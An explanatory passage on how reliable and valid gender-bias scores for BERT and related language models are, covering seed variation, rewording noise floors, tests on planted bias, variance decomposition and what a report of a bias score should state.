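If a measure is unreliable, the tester can keep the idea behind it and write more or better items. Adding items does not make an invalid measure valid, although the measure may assess something else well.

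One way to check a test's reliability is to retrain the model and repeat the test. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that this is complicated by the encoder itself being a kind of instrument for measuring how people use words. If the score changes after retraining, the test may be unstable, or the new model may really have a different bias.

### BERT models that differ only in their random seed

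A number called the seed determines BERT's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the smaller BERT that differed only in the seed. They then trained a small classifier on each copy's vectors to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on the Winogender sentences. Their bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the system's gender lean and the US labour statistics. A score of 0 means that the system's errors are unrelated to the share of men and women in each occupation.

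The 25 copies were almost equally accurate (mean 62.6%, standard deviation 1.2 points), but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one copy could therefore have reported almost no occupational bias or a strong one.

Some of this range comes from the classifier, which also starts from random values. To separate the two effects, Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers per copy and averaged their scores. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they instead averaged random sets of five classifiers drawn from all the copies, the standard deviation was only 0.05, so most of the variation comes from BERT's training. They then trained 25 more classifiers on each of five copies. Two of these copies averaged 0.37 and 0.57, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

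Those two copies really behave differently on this test. The test measures a single copy fairly reliably, but one copy's score is weak evidence about the method that produced that copy.

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, ran a similar experiment with intrinsic measures. They trained five copies of each size of BERT, again changing only the seed. These are the average gender scores and their standard deviations:

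| Benchmark | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 61.1 ± 1.7 |
| StereoSet | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |

This spread puts many published comparisons in doubt. On the CrowS-Pairs gender items, retraining either BERT or RoBERTa could easily reverse the original 0.7-point gap between them. ALBERT's 7-point lead over BERT is more substantial. If copies of ALBERT vary as much as copies of BERT, that lead is about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two single copies, which is about 3.5 points.

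Comparing five copies of each size is more informative. The larger BERT's 3.3-point lead on StereoSet is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02 in a standard t-test). The evidence for its 2.9-point lead on CrowS-Pairs is weaker (p is about 0.07).

Single items were much less stable than the averages. On many items, three copies preferred one sentence and two preferred the other. SEAT was even less stable, with several effect sizes positive for some copies and negative for others. Aribandi and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's training rewards accurate word probabilities but doesn't directly constrain the angles between sentence vectors. Two copies can then make similar predictions from differently arranged vectors.

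Ordinary quality checks would not reveal any of this. After fine-tuning, the five smaller copies classified the sentiment of film reviews with an accuracy of 91.2% and a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

### Occupation scores that change during training

It also matters when training stops. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) divided the probability of "he" by that of "she" in "[MASK] is a [profession]" for 923 professions. They used copies of RoBERTa saved during the second half of one training run, long after the model's error on its training task had levelled off.

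The ratios still varied, which Tang and Jiang measure with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.21 for the steadiest profession and 0.95 for the least steady. If a profession's ratio averages 2, it would typically differ from that average by about 0.4 at the lower value and 1.9 at the higher. The professions whose ratios varied most were not the rare ones, nor those where the model's predictions left it unclear whether a pronoun belonged in the gap.

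Tang and Jiang also compared five BERT runs with different seeds. They first averaged each profession's ratio over the late copies of a run, which removes much of the variation within that run. The scores from two runs still typically correlated at only about 0.60, so a list of BERT's most male-leaning professions would look quite different after retraining.

Averaging over several runs would help. If the correlation between single runs is r, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between two averages of k runs each:

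reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.60 and five runs, the result is 0.88.

The baseline correction adds its own instability, because the baseline comes from a single sentence and varied a lot during training. Each change in the baseline shifts the corrected scores of all 923 professions together and can alter how many appear to lean male. Tang and Jiang therefore warn against relying on a baseline from one template. Their own scores also come from one template at a time, and averaging over many templates might give steadier results.

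### The noise floor when items are reworded

Another way to repeat a measurement is to edit the test items without changing their meaning. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, uses such edits to estimate a noise floor, which is how far a bias score moves when nothing relevant to bias has changed. The study covers ten generative models and stereotypes about gender, race, religion and other characteristics, so its figures do not carry over directly to BERT, but the reasoning applies to any score that averages over items.

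Each of the 362 English items has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. Kumar calculates the average log probability per token of each, a and b, and combines them:

item score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and the models averaged 0.536. Kumar then reworded the items by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English. A typical model's average score moved by only 0.008, but the model made the same choice between the two continuations on only 70% of the items. If the choices before and after rewording had been unrelated, they would have matched on 50% to 53% of the items.

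An invented example with four items shows how both results can be true:

| Item | Original score | Score after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| **Average** | **0.54** | **0.54** |

The model reverses its choice on every item, but the increases and decreases cancel out. In Kumar's data, the change in an item's score had a standard deviation of 0.20. The average English item was only 0.12 from 0.5, so a typical change is large enough to reverse a preference.

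The cancelling follows a simple rule. If the changes average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n changes typically lies this far from zero:

expected distance = σ × √(2 / (πn))

With σ = 0.20 and n = 360, the expected distance is 0.008, the same as the measured noise floor. With 40 items, it would be 0.025. The average is therefore stable mostly because there are many items, and its stability does not show that any single item is dependable. Kumar's results show how much this stability depends on the sample. The German rewordings moved the average by 0.002 on all items but by 0.030 on a subset of 92.

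Some of the reversals probably come from clumsy machine translation. When Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the same 92 items without changing the words that distinguish the two continuations, the models' choice stayed the same 85% of the time. Even this careful rewording changed the answer on about one item in seven.

Kumar uses the noise floor to judge differences between languages. In Hindi, the models' average score was 0.030 lower than in English, clearly more than rewording produces. This lower average does not show that the models are fairer in Hindi. Across the seven languages tested, item scores stayed about as far from 0.5 as in English, but they correlated with the English scores at only 0.23, compared with 0.48 for reworded English. Either the models' preferences followed a different pattern or the translation changed what the items expressed, and the average cannot distinguish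 these possibilities from a weaker bias.

Detecting small differences requires many test items. Kumar estimates that a test needs about 850 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02 between two versions. Halving the gap would quadruple that number.

### Checking scores against a planted bias

To check whether a bias measurement is valid, a tester needs a model whose bias is already known, because repeating the measurement cannot show whether it is valid. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) created models with a known bias by fine-tuning BERT on artificial text.

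The researchers gave each of 258 occupations a gender rate, for example 60% male for nurses, and put the occupations into 30 templates with "he" or "she" chosen at that rate. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict the hidden pronouns, training five models for each of 66 combinations of average rate and spread between occupations (330 in total). Finally, they checked how well each measure recovered the planted rates of the individual occupations.

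The measure MAC averages a word's cosine distance from both male and female words. SAME, their own measure, divides WEAT's association for a single word by the distance between the average male and average female vectors, so SAME and WEAT rank occupations identically within one model. The last column of this table shows how much the overall score changed, as a share of the measure's full range, when they used a random half of the occupations.

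| Measure | Average correlation with planted rates | Change with half the occupations |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT | about 0.4 | 4.0% |
| SAME | about 0.4 | 0.2% |
| Direct bias | about 0.1 | 0.2% |
| MAC | about 0 | 0.1% |

MAC is the steadiest measure in the table but recovered none of the planted bias, so a score can be highly reliable and still invalid. Direct bias did poorly because of how it finds the gender direction. Schröder and colleagues compared the principal component it uses with the average difference between male and female words. The two directions were about 18 degrees apart where direct bias did much worse than SAME, and 11 degrees apart where the two measures did about equally well.

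WEAT and SAME worked well on some models and badly on others. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models store the planted rates in a form that cosines cannot detect. Another possibility is that fine-tuning barely changed these models' occupation vectors. It rewarded only correct pronouns, which a model might learn to predict without moving "nurse" closer to the male or female words. A low WEAT score would then describe the vectors accurately. The experiment provides a known answer only for the model's predictions, not for its vectors.

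Masked-word predictions matched the planted rates best, but the comparison favoured them. The researchers used only models whose masked-word predictions already had a correlation above 0.7 with those rates, and the fine-tuning task was nearly the same as the masked-word test. The result confirms that the models learned the planted rates, but it is weak evidence that masked-word tests are more valid for an ordinary BERT.

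WEAT's effect size also leaves out any lean toward one gender that all the occupations share. Schröder and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the mean of the word scores, which they call skew, and the standard deviation, which they call stereotype.

### Running a test on data without bias

Researchers can also check a bias test by running it on data that contain no bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated WEAT with 16 target words and 16 attribute words, drawing every cosine similarity at random from the same normal distribution. They set its standard deviation to 0.08, about the value they had observed for neutral words in static embeddings. They report that 38% of 10,000 simulated data sets gave an effect size of at least 1.27 in either direction, which would normally count as a large bias.

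This figure seems far too high for the standard formula. With eight words per set, d has a standard deviation of about 0.5 by chance alone, so values beyond ±1.27 should occur in just under 1% of data sets. Their permutation test on one random data set gives almost exactly that (p = 0.0086). Their plot's scale also runs to 5, although d cannot exceed 2, so the simulation probably used a different calculation.

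A milder version of their warning holds. With eight words per set, about 35% of data sets without any bias would have an effect size beyond ±0.5 under the standard formula, and about 12% would exceed ±0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. An effect size from sets this small is therefore weak evidence without a significance test.

The simulation also shows how averaging can make a small difference look large. Single cosines vary by 0.08, but each word's association is the difference between two averages of eight cosines, so it varies by only about 0.04. An effect size of 1.27 then corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 between the two sets of words, which is less than the variation in single cosines.

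A tester can run a similar check on a real encoder by sorting the gendered words into two groups at random and repeating the procedure, as Webster and colleagues did for DisCo. Besides neutral words, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use control words that describe people without any stereotype. If stereotyped words are no closer to "woman" than the control words are, their closeness is not evidence of a stereotype.

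### When two models can be ranked

The sources of variation matter most when a tester wants to say that one model is more biased than another. In this invented example, a tester scores several encoders with many templates and occupation words, and trains each encoder more than once. The variance of a single score, from one template and one word, splits into five parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
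|---|---|---|
| Model (its design and training method) | 0.04 | 20% |
| Training run | 0.01 | 5% |
| Template | 0.02 | 10% |
| Word | 0.09 | 45% |
| Remainder | 0.04 | 20% |

The template and word rows include only shifts that differ between models. If a template raises every model's score equally, the shift cancels when the tester compares the models on the same sentences.

Suppose model A averages 0.70 and model B 0.50. With R training runs per model, T templates and W words, the standard error of the gap is

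standard error = √(2 × (0.01/R + 0.02/T + 0.09/W + 0.04/(R × T × W)))

As a rule of thumb, the gap of 0.20 should be at least twice the standard error before the tester ranks the models.

| Runs per model | Templates | Words | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.262 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.247 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 0.168 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 0.110 | 1.8 |
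| 5 | 20 | 60 | 0.095 | 2.1 |

Only the last design supports a ranking. Words are the largest source of variance, but using ten times as many with a single template hardly helps, because the single template and the single run then account for nearly all the uncertainty. CEAT's random-effects model has the same weakness, since it samples more sentences but no new words or training runs.

The answer also depends on what the tester wants to compare. A developer choosing between two downloadable models does not need to know how other training runs would have turned out, so the formula can omit the training-run term. With one copy of each model, 20 templates and 60 words, the standard error is 0.071, and the gap is 2.8 times the standard error. The developer can rank these two copies, but a researcher could not conclude from the same data that model A's design leads to more bias.

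Sellam and colleagues give a real example. They trained 25 BERT models from scratch on text with randomly swapped pronouns, and compared them with 25 ordinary models that had received such text only in a short extra round of training. The average bias scores were 0.19 and 0.26. To test the difference, they repeatedly drew random samples, with replacement, from their own data:

| What they resampled | p-value |
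|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A tester who considered only the training runs would have called the difference highly significant. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.03 from the runs and 0.04 from the occupations. With 25 runs of each kind, the 60 occupations limit the precision more than the runs do, so adding occupations would help more than training more models.

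Comparing the same copies before and after a change is much more sensitive, because the large differences between copies mostly cancel out. The short extra round of training lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

### What to report with a score

Resampling does not catch programming errors, because the same error affects every sample. Kumar describes two that are easy to make with StereoSet and similar benchmarks. In one public release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, so a tester who assumes the opposite reverses every item. A token-counting error can also leave the first word of a continuation unscored, and in a pair such as "He was tired" and "She was tired" that is the only word that differs. When Kumar put labelling errors back into the program, the English average fell to 0.49 and no difference between languages remained significant.

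Aribandi and colleagues recommend limiting conclusions to the copy of the model that was tested, and Kumar recommends publishing a noise floor and the agreement between items. Together with the other results, this suggests that a report of a bias score should state:

- **The model:** the exact downloadable version, the number of training runs, and whether the conclusion concerns that version or the training method.
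- **The test:** every template and word list, the layer and vector or the predicted word, the formula, and any baseline.
- **The size of the effect:** the raw difference in cosines or probabilities as well as the standardised score, and the general lean separately from the differences between occupations.
- **The uncertainty:** how much the score varies across training runs, templates and words, with the number of each, and which of these the confidence interval covers.
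- **The noise floor:** how far the average moves when the items are reworded, and on what share of items the model keeps its choice.
- **The controls:** the score for randomly grouped gender words and for neutral words, and the result of reading a sample of items by hand to check their labels.
- **The evidence of validity:** whether the measure recovers a known bias, and whether anyone has linked it to behaviour in the kind of task for which the model is intended.
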